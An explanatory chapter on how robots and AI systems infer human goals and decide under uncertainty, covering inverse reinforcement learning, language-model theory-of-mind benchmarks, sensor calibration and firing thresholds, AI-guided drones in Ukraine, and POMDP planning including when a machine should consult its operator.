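A list of places can't capture everything a person wants. A squad may accept a longer route to stay under cover, but only up to a point, and less so when carrying a casualty. A reward function can express such trade-offs by assigning a number to each action in each situation. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates that function from behaviour. This is useful because the function carries over to new ground, whereas a robot that had only copied the squad's movements in one valley would have no movements to copy in the next.

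According to Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, early versions of the method, from 2000, looked for the reward function under which the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin. Noisy rationality largely replaced this approach after 2008 because it allows for mistakes.

This approach tolerates only random mistakes. Suppose a soldier wrongly believes that a bridge is down, and so takes a long way round that happens to lead past the supply point. The robot counts each step as separate evidence that the soldier is heading for the supply point, although all the steps result from one false belief. If ten steps in a row each favour the wrong goal by 0.6 to 0.4, a robot that started at even odds will be 98% sure of it. Researchers have dealt with some systematic errors by modelling them explicitly,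 for example by estimating how short-sighted a person's planning is along with what the person wants, but this corrects only for the errors included in the model.

### Why wants and mistakes can't be pulled apart

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a machine cannot work out people's errors from their behaviour alone, although it would be better if no one had to tell it what kind to expect.

The proof uses three objects. The policy, π, is what the person would do in every situation. The reward function, R, is what the person wants. The planner, p, turns those wants into actions, and contains all of the person's good sense, bad habits and biases. The machine observes π and looks for a planner and a reward function such that p(R) = π. The theorem states that for any policy and any reward function, some planner satisfies this equation. The proof is to choose the planner that produces π no matter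 what the reward is.

A soldier who always walks to the aid post might therefore be any of these:

- someone who wants to get there and chooses sensibly
- someone who wants to avoid it and picks the worst available action every time
- someone who wants nothing and walks there out of pure habit
- someone who values each individual step for its own sake, so that nothing they do could ever be a mistake

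More footage would not help, because the theorem already assumes the machine knows what the soldier would do in every situation. The machine can predict everything the soldier does and still not know what the soldier wants. Likewise, the detective in Anscombe's example could have a perfect copy of the shopping list and still not know what the shopper wants. In practice, whatever a robot does to help such a soldier, at least one reward function that fits all the evidence would make that choice at least half as bad as the worst one available.

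Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that a machine can't rule out the last three explanations, silly as they seem, by preferring simple ones. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Turning a sensible explanation into its opposite takes only two minus signs, one on the wants and one on the planner, so the two are about equally simple. The habit explanation is probably simpler than the true one, because it leaves out the long, messy account of how people make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last claim but don't prove it, and the whole result depends on a reasonable choice of programming language, since an odd enough language could make any explanation short.

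People infer each other's wants all the time, though, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this but reply that the theorem applies to people too, so people must share assumptions about what counts as a sensible want or an understandable mistake that they did not get from observing behaviour alone. A machine could have such "normative assumptions" built in. Armstrong and Mindermann also point to a promising attempt by other researchers, in which a learned planner starts out close to noisy rationality and then adjusts to fit someone who errs systematically.

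That answer is convincing for the soldier. It only requires assuming that people mostly walk towards the places they want to reach, which nobody would object to building in. The theorem matters more when the assumption is in doubt, as with the farmer who digs at night. Whether the machine treats that as a reasonable way to water a field depends on what its engineers consider sensible. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and other work finding that basic intuitions about rationality vary between cultures. An engineer's assumptions are therefore likely to fit the engineer's own army better than the villagers that army is watching.

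The theorem also applies when the machine asks the person directly, because an answer is one more piece of behaviour, and the machine has to assume it is honest.

### Learning from examples instead

Engineers can also skip the assumption of rationality and estimate from data how people with each goal behave. Baker and colleagues contrasted their approach with earlier systems that needed a large set of observed actions to do this. A model of rational planning can predict behavior on a street that nobody has filmed, as long as it has a map. A model learned from data is more reliable where people's habits depart from efficient planning. If farmers in a district often dig at night, the data will include this, and the model need not classify it as unusual.

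Correct labels are harder to get for goals than for movement. A system that forecasts movement can learn from raw tracks, because the next few seconds of each track provide the correct answer, but a system that reports goals needs examples in which somebody knew the goal. An army can get these from its own soldiers by asking them. For people laying mines, it mostly has the cases it discovered, so the training data is missing the people who were careful enough to escape notice.

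### Language models as readers of minds

Large language models don't need a list of goals. Their training text is full of people explaining why they and others did things, so a model that reads a description of the digger might suggest irrigation as a goal even if the engineers forgot to include it. This could ease the problem of the missing goal, but the tests below mostly cover the part of theory of mind that concerns beliefs, so they don't measure whether it does.

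The standard test of false-belief understanding is the Sally-Anne task from child psychology. Sally puts an object in one place and leaves the room, and Anne moves it. Someone who understands that Sally has a false belief will expect her to look in the original place. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 solved about as many such tasks as a six-year-old in one study, scored about ten percentage points below people on a purpose-built set in another, and often failed when researchers slightly altered a familiar story. One alteration made the container transparent, so nobody had reason to be wrong about its contents. Many of these errors seem to have occurred because the model did not infer that people can see into a transparent container, rather than because it could not represent a belief.

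*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that frontier models now match people's scores on many theory-of-mind tests, though small changes to the wording still disrupt their performance. It also describes work on two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, in which researchers could read both what was true in a story and what a character believed from the models' internal activity. The representation of the character's belief shifted with changes to the prompt that should have made no difference, but the representation of what was true remained stable.

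In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) traced how models get the right answers, working mainly with Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small open model. One group of attention heads, the components that pass information between words, tracks whether a representation still matches the current state of the world. A later group retrieves the answer. The same pattern appeared when the story was about an out-of-date photograph and involved no mind.

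A mechanism that treats photographs and people alike can still detect something useful. Like an old photograph, the beliefs of a soldier working from yesterday's map may no longer match the world, and the mechanism can pick up that mismatch. But photographs have no aims, so the mechanism can't by itself establish what a person is trying to do.

### Acting on a belief

A robot that can correctly answer questions about what its teammates know may still fail to act on those answers. Three evaluations from 2026 test this by requiring models to act rather than only answer questions. They used models from mid-2026 or earlier, and developers have since released stronger ones, so low scores may be out of date. The tests also state most of the goals openly, so models have to infer what others know more than what others want.

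In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) had two players, each with a profession, try to pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. The rules tell both players which of them knows the other's profession. For example, a nurse and a sailor might see "syringe", "anchor", "watch" and "house". If each knows the other's profession, they should choose "watch", which suits both. If only the nurse knows, both should choose "anchor". If neither knows, the neutral "house" is the best bet.

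Fourteen models played 90 games each. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right almost every time when one or both players knew the other's job. Most of the others, which were largely small open models, were right only 20% to 30% of the time when just one player knew, typically because that player didn't account for what the other didn't know. When neither player knew the other's job, most models scored between 10% and 30% even with a prompt telling them to think about the other player's knowledge, and almost all failed without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro also struggled in these games without that prompt. It may also have had an advantage because it generated the ten scenarios and so chose which words were supposed to go with which jobs.

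*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could make simulated characters believe particular things by moving objects and sending people in and out of rooms. For example, to make a guard believe that a laptop is in the office when it isn't, a model could let the guard see it there, send the guard away and then move the laptop. The 600 tasks took place in five settings, one of them a military base. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of the tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the 40 human participants, although its results varied more between settings than theirs did.

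Slater and colleagues also turned each task into a set of questions to compare answering with acting. On tasks involving false beliefs, Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about eight times as high when it only had to answer questions as when it had to act. For GPT-5, they found no significant difference. This is some evidence that the gap between answering and acting shrinks as models improve, at least in a simulation where the characters do nothing unless the model moves them.

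*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports much less encouraging results. Its agents share a simulated house, but each has private information, cannot enter some rooms and can send only a few messages. The researchers kept only tasks that agents could complete when they all knew everything, so that physical clumsiness would not affect the scores. They ran each task three times and asked the agents at the end of each run what their partners knew. On the hard half of the benchmark, none of the seven models completed any task in all three runs, yet they answered 45% of these questions correctly on average.

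Those two figures measure different things, because the first requires three successes in a row and the second is an average over single runs. Counting single runs for both, the models completed about 5% of the hard tasks and answered 45% of the questions. The gap is still wide, but the results are different on the standard half of the benchmark. Four of the seven models scored as follows, in percentages of single runs.

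| Model | Standard tasks completed | Standard questions answered | Hard tasks completed | Hard questions answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
| o3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |

On the standard tasks, both Gemini models did better at acting than at answering, and GPT-5.4 did equally well at both. All seven models answered more questions correctly on the hard tasks than on the standard ones, which is odd if the questions measure how well a model understands its partners. The program that wrote the hard tasks worked mostly from examples that earlier models had failed to complete, which partly explains the low completion rates. The benchmark shows that these models coordinated badly and unreliably, but it is weak evidence that models in general can report beliefs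 and can't act on them.

Its account of individual failures is more useful to anyone building a robot teammate. Juneja and colleagues examined 40 failures by hand and attributed 37 to mishandled knowledge. In one, an agent knew which cabinet its partners needed but told them only after they had used up their messages and put the object on the wrong one. In another, an agent opened a fridge as required but never told the teammates whose part of the job depended on knowing it was open.

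## Perception good enough to base a decision on

A machine can infer intent only from the actions it recognises, and it sometimes misidentifies them. The robot that watched a soldier take three steps towards an aid post estimated a 77% probability that the soldier was heading there. If its camera gets the direction of one step in four wrong, the same three steps justify a probability of only about 65%, but the robot will still report 77% unless its designers accounted for the errors.

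Whether 65% is good enough depends on what the robot does next. It is plenty for deciding which way to turn to keep the soldier in view, because a wrong guess wastes only a second or two. It is probably too low for driving ahead to the aid post with the squad's only stretcher. How accurate perception must be therefore depends on the decision and on the consequences of each kind of mistake.

### How sure is sure enough

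Suppose a drone's camera shows a man with something long on his shoulder, which may be a rocket launcher or a length of pipe. Let p be the probability that it is a launcher, and assume for simplicity that firing is right if and only if it is one. Let W be the loss from firing at a man with a pipe, and H the loss from holding fire when the man has a launcher. Correct choices have zero loss.

The expected cost of firing is then (1 − p) × W, and the expected cost of holding fire is p × H. Firing is the cheaper choice when

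(1 − p) × W < p × H

which rearranges to

p > W / (W + H)

If a wrongful shot is 99 times as bad as wrongly holding back, W is 99, H is 1 and the threshold is 99%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. The threshold depends only on the ratio of W to H, which somebody has to choose because it can't be determined from any amount of video.

The threshold can be very different for another decision about the same man, such as whether an approaching convoy should stop. Stopping for a pipe delays the convoy by a few minutes, while driving on towards a launcher may lose a vehicle and its crew. If those losses are weighted 1 and 99, the convoy should stop once the probability of a launcher passes 1%. A reading of 60% from a camera system is therefore ample reason to stop, but far too low to justify a shot. The formula leaves out the option of waiting for a better look, which is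 often better than either choice.

All of this assumes that the reported probability is accurate. If the system reports 99% for each of 100 men and soldiers fire every time, they will shoot about one man who was carrying a pipe, provided the system is well calibrated. If it is right only 90% of the time when it reports 99%, they will shoot ten. When shooting a man with a pipe is 99 times as bad as failing to shoot an armed man, those ten shots are as bad as failing to shoot 990 armed men. Never firing would have left only 90 armed men unshot, so the soldiers followed the rule correctly and did eleven times as badly as if they had done nothing. They had no way to notice, because the screen shows 99% in both cases.

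Checking calibration at this level takes a lot of data. To be 95% confident that a system's error rate is below 1%, testers need about 300 independent cases without a mistake, and they need to know the truth about each one. They can arrange that on a test range, but in a war they seldom learn what 300 men were carrying, and a strike may destroy the evidence.

### If the duty is not a cost

A critic can reject the formula at its first step, arguing that the duty not to attack a protected person (someone the law of war forbids attacking, such as a civilian who takes no part in the fighting) should not be weighed against other harms. Under the formula, though, if the possible launcher threatens a full troop carrier, H might rise from 1 to 99, which lowers the threshold from 99% to 50%. The man with the pipe then has much less protection because of who is driving past, even though he has done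 nothing to lose it.

Making W infinite doesn't solve this, because the threshold then becomes 100%. No observer ever reaches that, so nobody could ever fire. A pacifist might accept that result, but the law of war permits some attacks.

The objection seems right about attacks on people, but the formula is still useful. Soldiers who accept the duty still have fallible perception, so they need some standard of certainty. That standard becomes a fixed minimum, like the legal rule that a person counts as a civilian in case of doubt, although the legal rule doesn't specify a number. High stakes can raise the requirement above the minimum but never lower it below. The formula still applies in full to decisions that don't involve attacking anyone, such as whether to stop the convoy. Calibration matters as much as before, because a 99% minimum gives much less protection if the system is right only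 90% of the time when it reports 99% certainty.

### What goes wrong between the scene and the label

The simplest obstacle is occlusion, when something blocks the view. If a tree hides one end of the tube, software can only guess at the missing part from what usually goes with a man and half a tube. Clutter adds similar-looking objects, such as the poles and gutters in a builder's yard. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report from a Washington think tank, found that the dense towns of eastern Ukraine often confuse both sophisticated sensors and well-trained operators. Fog, rain, snow and darkness also make ordinary and infrared cameras less effective.

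Target recognition has improved considerably. According to CSIS, software on Ukrainian drones once recognised targets from about 300 metres, and now does so from an average of 1 km in combat and up to 2 km in the best conditions. Through the same lens, an object at 1 km covers only about an eleventh as many pixels as it does at 300 metres, so the software has much less detail to work with. But these figures measure range, not accuracy, and the software can still lock on to the wrong object.

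Engineers can add a second sensor and combine the readings, a technique called sensor fusion. This helps most when the sensors fail for different reasons. If a camera and a microphone each give the wrong answer 10% of the time, independently, both will be wrong in only 1% of cases. In thick smoke, a camera and a laser rangefinder may both fail, and the second sensor then adds almost nothing. The Defense Science Board noted in 2012 that existing methods could isolate independent faults in a fully modelled system, but that much work remained on faults that depend on one another. A second sensor is also useful when it measures something the first cannot. CSIS describes how a thermal camera on a drone from the American firm Skydio helps operators judge whether a vehicle was recently active or has been abandoned.

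Some objects are missing from the training data. Like a goal recogniser with a goal missing from its list, a recogniser trained on ten kinds of object will often label an eleventh as whichever of the ten it most resembles, and may do so with high confidence. CSIS reports that when a new drone or weapon appears, one Ukrainian team needs about a week to record enough of the sound it makes to retrain the team's acoustic sensors.

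Models can also make mistakes on familiar objects when conditions differ from those in the training data, a problem known as distribution shift. For example, a model that learned to recognise tanks from summer footage may miss one under snow. Overall accuracy can hide these mistakes. Suppose a system makes 1,000 reports at 99% confidence, 900 in clear weather and 100 in fog. If it is right 99.9% of the time in clear weather and 90% of the time in fog, it is right 98.9% of the time overall. Its confidence looks very well calibrated, even though one in ten of its reports in fog is wrong.

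The usual remedy is to collect data where the system will operate. CSIS found that Ukrainian engineers frequently retrain their models on new footage from the front. Russia may be doing the same over Kyiv. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports the analyst Ivan Luzghin's argument that Russia sent about 60 to 65 jet-powered drones at the city in daylight over 48 hours partly to calibrate their optical guidance. Luzghin is inferring Russian motives from the outside, but his argument makes technical sense because a model tuned on footage of Kyiv will encounter fewer unfamiliar scenes there.

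Unlike bad weather, an enemy deliberately looks for a model's weak points. Both armies in Ukraine put out inflatable tanks and false artillery positions. CSIS lists such decoys among the most pressing problems for automatic recognition, yet also credits AI with exposing decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye. Both can be true, because a model trained on last month's decoys may detect those and still mistake next month's for real equipment. A system that is right 99% of the time on ordinary scenes could be wrong nearly every time on the few scenes that an enemy has set up to fool it.

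### From pixels to meaning

Even with a clear view of a familiar, genuine object, a machine has to turn pixels into a label that bears on the decision. This is the symbol-grounding problem, which the Defense Science Board described as extracting information and creating symbols that carry meaning. In the board's example, a ground vehicle faces vegetation. A range sensor can detect a surface ahead, but the vehicle has to determine whether that surface is a bush it can drive over, a rock among the weeds, or tall weeds at the edge of a creek bed.

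Engineers can check the label "drivable" by letting a test vehicle drive into the bush, but they have no such test for "hostile". CSIS describes software from the Ukrainian company ZIR System that recognises infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery and tanks, among other things. The label "minivan" refers mostly to a shape. Before attacking a minivan, a commander also needs to know how it is being used, including whether it is carrying ammunition or a family.

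Vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, make part of this step easier. Such a model can describe a whole scene, such as a man with a spade beside a ditch, but not what is inside the van. The larger models need far more computing power than a small drone can carry. DroneXL's *Ukraine's AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) points out that a drone's neural networks must run on small, light computers, which limits how complex their decisions can be. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) likewise found that narrow tasks such as homing and pattern recognition are easier to run on drones because they need little memory or processing power. A large model could run at headquarters instead, but only while the drone's video gets through the jamming.

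### The gaps of 2012

According to the Defense Science Board, machines in 2012 could recognise well-specified objects and events on their own under favourable conditions. In harder conditions, they could point human analysts to areas worth checking. Their understanding of activity over time was limited. The board named eight gaps in perception, and the evidence in CSIS's report shows uneven progress on them.

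| Gap in 2012 | Recent evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Combining what separate vehicles perceive, beyond icons on a map | Much narrower: Ukraine's forces increasingly require reconnaissance systems to feed a shared live picture |
| Keeping crewed and uncrewed aircraft apart in crowded airspace | Sharing airspace is still hard: Ukraine's own jamming frequently disrupts its drones |
| Spotting threats that appear suddenly | Narrower for aircraft: a phone app puts civilians' sightings of drones and missiles on an air-defence map within seven seconds |
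| Detecting obstacles at speed in rough ground, in towns and among people | Better in the air, where Skydio's drone builds a 3D map from six cameras, than on the ground, where Ukrainian firms have barely started on autonomous navigation |
| Using several kinds of sensor together | Under way in intelligence systems, though guidance modules for cheap attack drones often rely on one camera |
| Too much money for new sensors, too little for software to interpret them | Largely reversed: vision software now runs on cheap boards with ordinary cameras |
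| Coping with failed or spoofed sensors | Partly solved: some long-range drones find their position by comparing camera images with stored maps when satellite navigation fails |
| Perception for robot arms | Little sign of change in the field: people remotely controlled the ground robots that cleared mines in an attack near Lyptsi in December 2024 |

Most progress has been in finding and following equipment. CSIS found that in early 2025, target recognition on Ukraine's front was still limited to basic object recognition and tracking. That is enough to find a tank, but to tell a farmer from someone laying mines, a machine must recognise what a person is doing over several minutes.

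### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

Ukraine has used machine perception on a large scale in terminal guidance, which steers a drone through the last part of an attack. The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone flies it by watching video from its nose, but jamming or a hill often cuts the radio link near the target. With terminal guidance, the pilot finds the target and flips a switch while the link still works. Software then draws a box around the target, and one algorithm tracks it while another flies the drone. The TFL-1 system does this for the last 400 to 500 metres, according to Velhan in *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*. CSIS puts the module's cost at $50 to $100.

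CSIS reports that such guidance raises the success rate of strikes from about 10–20% to 70–80%, so that one or two drones can do what used to take eight or nine. These figures come from interviews, some with companies that make the equipment, rather than from a controlled trial. The gain is smaller for highly skilled pilots, who already succeed 30–50% of the time without guidance, so reaching 70–80% would roughly double their success rate. Success is also defined fairly loosely, because the drone will probably hit the tank or trench but not necessarily its weakest point.

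The technology spread quickly. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, compared with a total of nearly two million drones that year. Breaking Defense (2025) reported an estimate that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025. In mid-2025, Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI* cited the Institute for the Study of War's finding that neither side was yet fielding AI drones at scale. By October, DroneXL was describing last-mile targeting as fairly standard across Ukraine's FPV fleet. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the institute distinguished drones with narrow functions such as target lock from fully AI-powered ones.

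Sources also disagree about how well Ukraine's AI drones hit moving targets. Euromaidan Press reported in the war's fourth year that they couldn't do so reliably, although manufacturers had told CSIS that one widely used system could strike vehicles travelling at up to 80 km/h. More recent fighting supports the manufacturers' claim. Axe (2026) reported in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that fixed-wing drones with AI targeting had been hitting Russian supply convoys since that spring, in a zone reaching about 150 miles behind the front.

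These figures measure how often a drone hits the target its pilot chose, so none of them is the p in the threshold formula. A drone that follows a van and hits it counts as a success no matter who was inside. The pilot identified the target, and the software only had to track a patch of pixels.

The pilot's judgement can also go out of date. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* reports that the systems can lock on to people as well as vehicles and continue under heavy jamming. At 100 km/h, a drone takes about 16 seconds to cover 450 metres. If a soldier drops his rifle and raises his hands in that time and the link is down, the pilot cannot call off the strike.

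Some systems now do more of the work of finding targets. Martyshchenko (2026), in a Ukrainian-language report for Radio Svoboda, quotes an enthusiastic remark that AI can pick out a target from a kilometre away when the person may not see it. This is useful, but a pilot who can't see the target can't check what it is. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) covers a test two years earlier in which ten quadcopters, instructed to destroy everything they encountered, flew towards the front near Bakhmut and reportedly killed two Russian soldiers. The drone-maker confirmed the deaths, although Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) still treated the account as unconfirmed two months later. Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage.

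A drone ordered to destroy everything in an area needs only simple perception. It has to detect people, but it doesn't have to tell soldiers from anyone else, because the planners have already assumed that everyone there is a soldier. If that assumption is wrong, the drone can attack people who aren't soldiers.

Russia has gone further in places where the assumption is plainly false. Kryzhanivska reports that Russian forces struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with autonomously guided drones, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator, using single-board computers that cost about $100. *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv* (Stanovych, 2026) quotes an adviser to President Zelenskyy as saying that drones that lose their target over the city now strike wherever they happen to be. Using a drone this way in effect sets the threshold for striking at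 zero.

### Weapons that aim at objects

Many fielded autonomous weapons aim at objects, so they avoid most of the problem of reading people. In July 2026 the US Marine Corps chose the Bullfrog, a gun turret that uses AI to detect, track and aim at drones (Military Times, *US Marine Corps turns to AI-powered Bullfrog as drone threats expand*, 2026). JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* counts the Bullfrog as an autonomous weapon system under the Pentagon's definition, though a person may still decide whether to fire a gun that aims itself. The Marines have also fielded a system to counter small drones at five installations (Marine Corps Systems Command, *PM GBAD successfully demonstrates kinetic interceptor capability*, 2026).

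A drone in the sky is easier to classify than a person in a street. It often has a plain background, it has no protected status, and classifying it doesn't require inferring anyone's intent. The consequences of firing or holding fire are also different. The manufacturer of the Bullfrog gun puts the cost of shooting down a drone at as little as $10. If letting an attack drone through is nine times as bad as firing at a bird, the threshold for firing is only a 10% probability that the object is an attack drone.

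That calculation leaves out the bullets that miss and fall to the ground, and the friendly drones that may be flying in the same airspace. According to the manufacturer, the machine-gun version can also attack drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds. That is about the weight of a loaded two-seat light aeroplane, so someone still has to check that a target of that size has no pilot on board.

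## Deciding when the situation is uncertain and changing

Waiting for a better look is often wiser than deciding immediately whether to fire, but it helps with only some kinds of uncertainty. For example, a robot carrying water to a squad might have to choose between crossing a bridge and taking a longer road. That choice could be hard for four different reasons.

The robot may face a risk with known odds. If trials showed that robots of this model get stuck in wet clay on one crossing in twenty, it can work out which route is better on average. Looking at the clay again won't show whether the robot will get stuck this time.

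The robot may observe only part of the situation. It can't see from the fork whether the bridge is standing or down. Here a better view would help a great deal.

The world may also change while the robot plans. If the river is rising, a picture of the bridge becomes more out of date the longer the robot spends computing. The problem is harder when an adversary watches the robot and responds to it.

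Finally, something may happen that the robot's model does not contain. Suppose villagers are holding a wedding on the bridge. If the software can only represent the bridge as standing or fallen, it will interpret the wedding as one of those, just as a goal recogniser can only pick from its list of goals. Engineers can account for a rare event, such as a flash flood, by giving it a probability of one in ten thousand, but they can't give a probability to an event they haven't thought of.

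Treating one of these conditions as another leads to bad decisions. For example, a robot that treats the bridge as a gamble with known odds will never drive up a hill to look at it.

### Planning with a belief

The standard mathematical model of acting on incomplete information is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and the action taken, so earlier history adds nothing. Kurniawati (2021), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs) and Robotics*, defines it by six parts:

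- S, the possible states, such as "bridge standing" and "bridge down"
- A, the actions the robot can take
- O, the observations it might receive
- T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′
- Z(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′
- R, the reward for taking an action in a given state

The robot never knows the true state. It keeps a belief, b, which gives a probability to each possible state, and updates it after each action and observation:

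b′(s′) ∝ Z(s′, a, o) × Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s)

The sum runs over every state s the robot might have been in and predicts how the world has changed. Z then corrects that prediction using what the robot observed. This is Bayes' rule again, with an added step to account for change in the world.

To choose an action, the robot compares long-term values. The value of a belief is

V(b) = max over a of [R(b, a) + γ Σ P(o | b, a) V(b′)]

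This adds the immediate reward to the average value of the beliefs the robot might hold next. The factor γ, a number below one, makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose the bridge route takes 10 minutes if the bridge is standing and 60 if the robot has to turn back, while the long road always takes 30. The robot assigns a 70% probability to the bridge standing. It could also drive 4 minutes up a hill, where its camera would report the state of the bridge correctly 90% of the time.

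| Choice | Expected time in minutes |
| --- | --- |
| Head for the bridge | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 60 = 25 |
| Take the long road | 30 |
| Look from the hill, then choose | 4 + 0.66 × 12.3 + 0.34 × 30 = 22.3 |

There is a 66% chance that the camera indicates the bridge is standing. The robot's belief that it is standing then rises to 95%, and the bridge route takes 12.3 minutes on average. If the camera indicates that the bridge is down, the belief falls to 21% and the robot takes the long road. Driving up the hill brings the robot no closer to the squad, but it saves nearly three minutes on average. As Kurniawati points out, the POMDP automatically balances gathering information against reaching the goal, so engineers don't need a separate rule for when to look.

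Now suppose the river is rising and has a 20% chance of carrying away a standing bridge in any ten minutes. If the bridge is at the far end of the ten-minute drive, a robot that has just seen it standing should expect a 76% chance of finding it there. If the robot first spends another twenty minutes planning, that chance drops to 49%. The long road is better whenever the chance is below 60%, so after the delay the robot should take the long road, even though it has seen nothing new.

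The hidden state can include a person's intent. Kurniawati gives human-robot collaboration as an example, because the robot doesn't know the person's intentions and so can't be sure how the person will react. The goal probabilities from inverse planning then become part of the belief, and the robot can act to improve them, as the patrol did when it shone a laser on the ground. At the National Academies workshop, Manuela Veloso recommended adding models of people to POMDPs for this purpose, but she also doubted that a robot always needs to know why someone wants it to go to the door.

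### Why robots settle for approximate plans

Nobody can solve a large POMDP exactly in a reasonable time. The problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. One reason is the number of states. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a village produce more than a million possible states, and a belief assigns a probability to each. Another reason is the number of possible futures. With five actions and five observations, each step has 25 possible outcomes, so there are about 95 trillion possible ten-step futures.

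According to Kurniawati, most test problems once had fewer than 30 states, and the best algorithms still took many hours. The breakthrough was a program that found a good plan for a pursuit problem with 870 states, though it took about 50 hours. It considered only a sample of the beliefs the robot could reach from its starting point. From each belief in the sample, it simulated every action one step ahead and added the new belief that differed most from those already in the sample.

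Later programs use faster versions of the same idea. Most can stop at any moment and return the best plan found so far, so engineers usually decide when to stop them based on the time available. Some calculate a plan before the mission, which leaves the robot little computing to do along the way. Others replan before every action, which suits changing conditions better but requires more onboard computing power.

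Kurniawati concludes that these approximate plans are good enough to make many real robots substantially more robust. They are weaker against rare disasters, since a program that samples a few thousand likely futures may never sample the one in which the dam upstream fails. The Defense Science Board similarly worried that probabilistic methods in perception were susceptible to "black swan" situations, which have a low probability but very bad consequences. Sampling also can't produce an event that is missing from the model's states, such as the wedding.

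### Noticing that a plan has stopped working

By 2012, according to the Defense Science Board, planning programs could already produce near-optimal plans with thousands of actions. The board was more concerned about carrying out those plans, which requires a machine to monitor the world, detect when events don't match the plan, and adjust. It listed four open questions about how to do this.

One question was what to monitor, given limited sensors and computing power. The water robot could monitor only what its plan depends on, checking the bridge and ignoring the weather in the next valley, but it would then miss changes in any fact that the engineers didn't know the plan depended on.

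A more general check, as with goal recognition, is to look at the probabilities before dividing them by their total. If the robot keeps observing things to which its model gave a probability near zero, the model is probably missing something. This check might still miss the wedding, because a crowd can block a camera's view of the deck much as wreckage can.

False alarms limit how useful any such check can be. The board noted that systems for spotting unusual events struggle to achieve high detection rates without raising an unacceptable number of false alarms. If a robot runs a check every second and one check in a thousand raises a false alarm, its operator gets a false alarm about every 17 minutes. An operator with ten such robots gets one about every 100 seconds.

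The board also asked when a machine should replan alone and when it should consult the user. A panel at the National Academies workshop proposed that the machine keep estimating the plan's probability of success and call in a person when the estimate falls below a threshold. The panel's moderator, Andreas Hofmann, stressed that the machine has to call early. A robot that calls for help at the water's edge gives its operator fewer options than one that calls at the fork. Hofmann also warned that people do the same task in many different ways, so an unfamiliar method can look like a failing plan.

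The remaining question was whether a machine should pursue different objectives when it replans. The board's example was stability, which means changing the existing plan as little as possible. If soldiers have already set out to meet the robot at the bridge, a new route that saves the robot two minutes may leave them waiting in the wrong place.

Even a perfect monitor would only compare the world with the plan's stated objectives. The board observed that people can't always state their objectives precisely enough for a computer to optimise. A commander may dislike the long road because it passes a school, and may not think to mention this until the robot proposes that route. The board wanted planners to explain their reasoning and offer alternatives at the points where a person could help most.

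### Whether to act or ask

Suppose a machine is 80% sure which action its commander wants, and a wrong action would do 100 units of harm. Acting at once would then do 0.2 × 100 = 20 units of harm on average. Asking removes the uncertainty, so the only harm comes from the delay. The machine should ask if the delay would do less than 20 units of harm, and act at once if it would do more.

More generally, asking is better when

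cost of delay < probability of being wrong × cost of being wrong

If the penalty for a delay is 5, the machine should ask unless it is more than 95% sure, but if the penalty is 25, it should act alone as soon as it is more than 75% sure. A change in the pace of the fighting can be enough to shift the threshold, even if the commander and the machine's knowledge stay the same.

A bad radio link has a similar effect. Suppose that asking adds 5 to the expected loss whether or not a reply comes, and that the machine acts on its best guess, with an expected loss of 20, if it hears nothing. If half of its questions get a reply, the expected loss from asking is 5 + 0.5 × 20 = 15, which is less than the 20 from not asking. If only a fifth get a reply, it is 5 + 0.8 × 20 = 21, so the machine should stop asking. Fast combat and bad radio links can therefore remove the human from the decision without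 anyone having chosen to do so.

The right choice depends on how accurate the machine's probability estimate is and whether people can correct its mistakes. If the estimate is 80% but the machine is right only 60% of the time in such cases, the expected loss from acting is 40, so it should ask even when the loss from delay is 25. If the 80% estimate is accurate and someone can reverse a wrong turn with a loss of only 10, the expected loss from acting is 2, and asking about every turn would be a nuisance.

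Designers can also specify actions that the machine must never take without permission, whatever the result of the calculation, so that it waits when it gets no answer over the link. This rule is like the fixed minimum in the discussion of attacks on people, but it requires permission instead of certainty. However, an enemy can then stop the machine by jamming it, which gives an army under pressure a reason to relax the rule.

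A robot can avoid some of the dilemma by asking early. If the routes to both possible destinations follow the same road for the next ten minutes, it can send its question and keep driving without losing time. Pilots using terminal guidance in Ukraine also decide early, picking the target before the link fails. But whoever answers early can't take later events into account.

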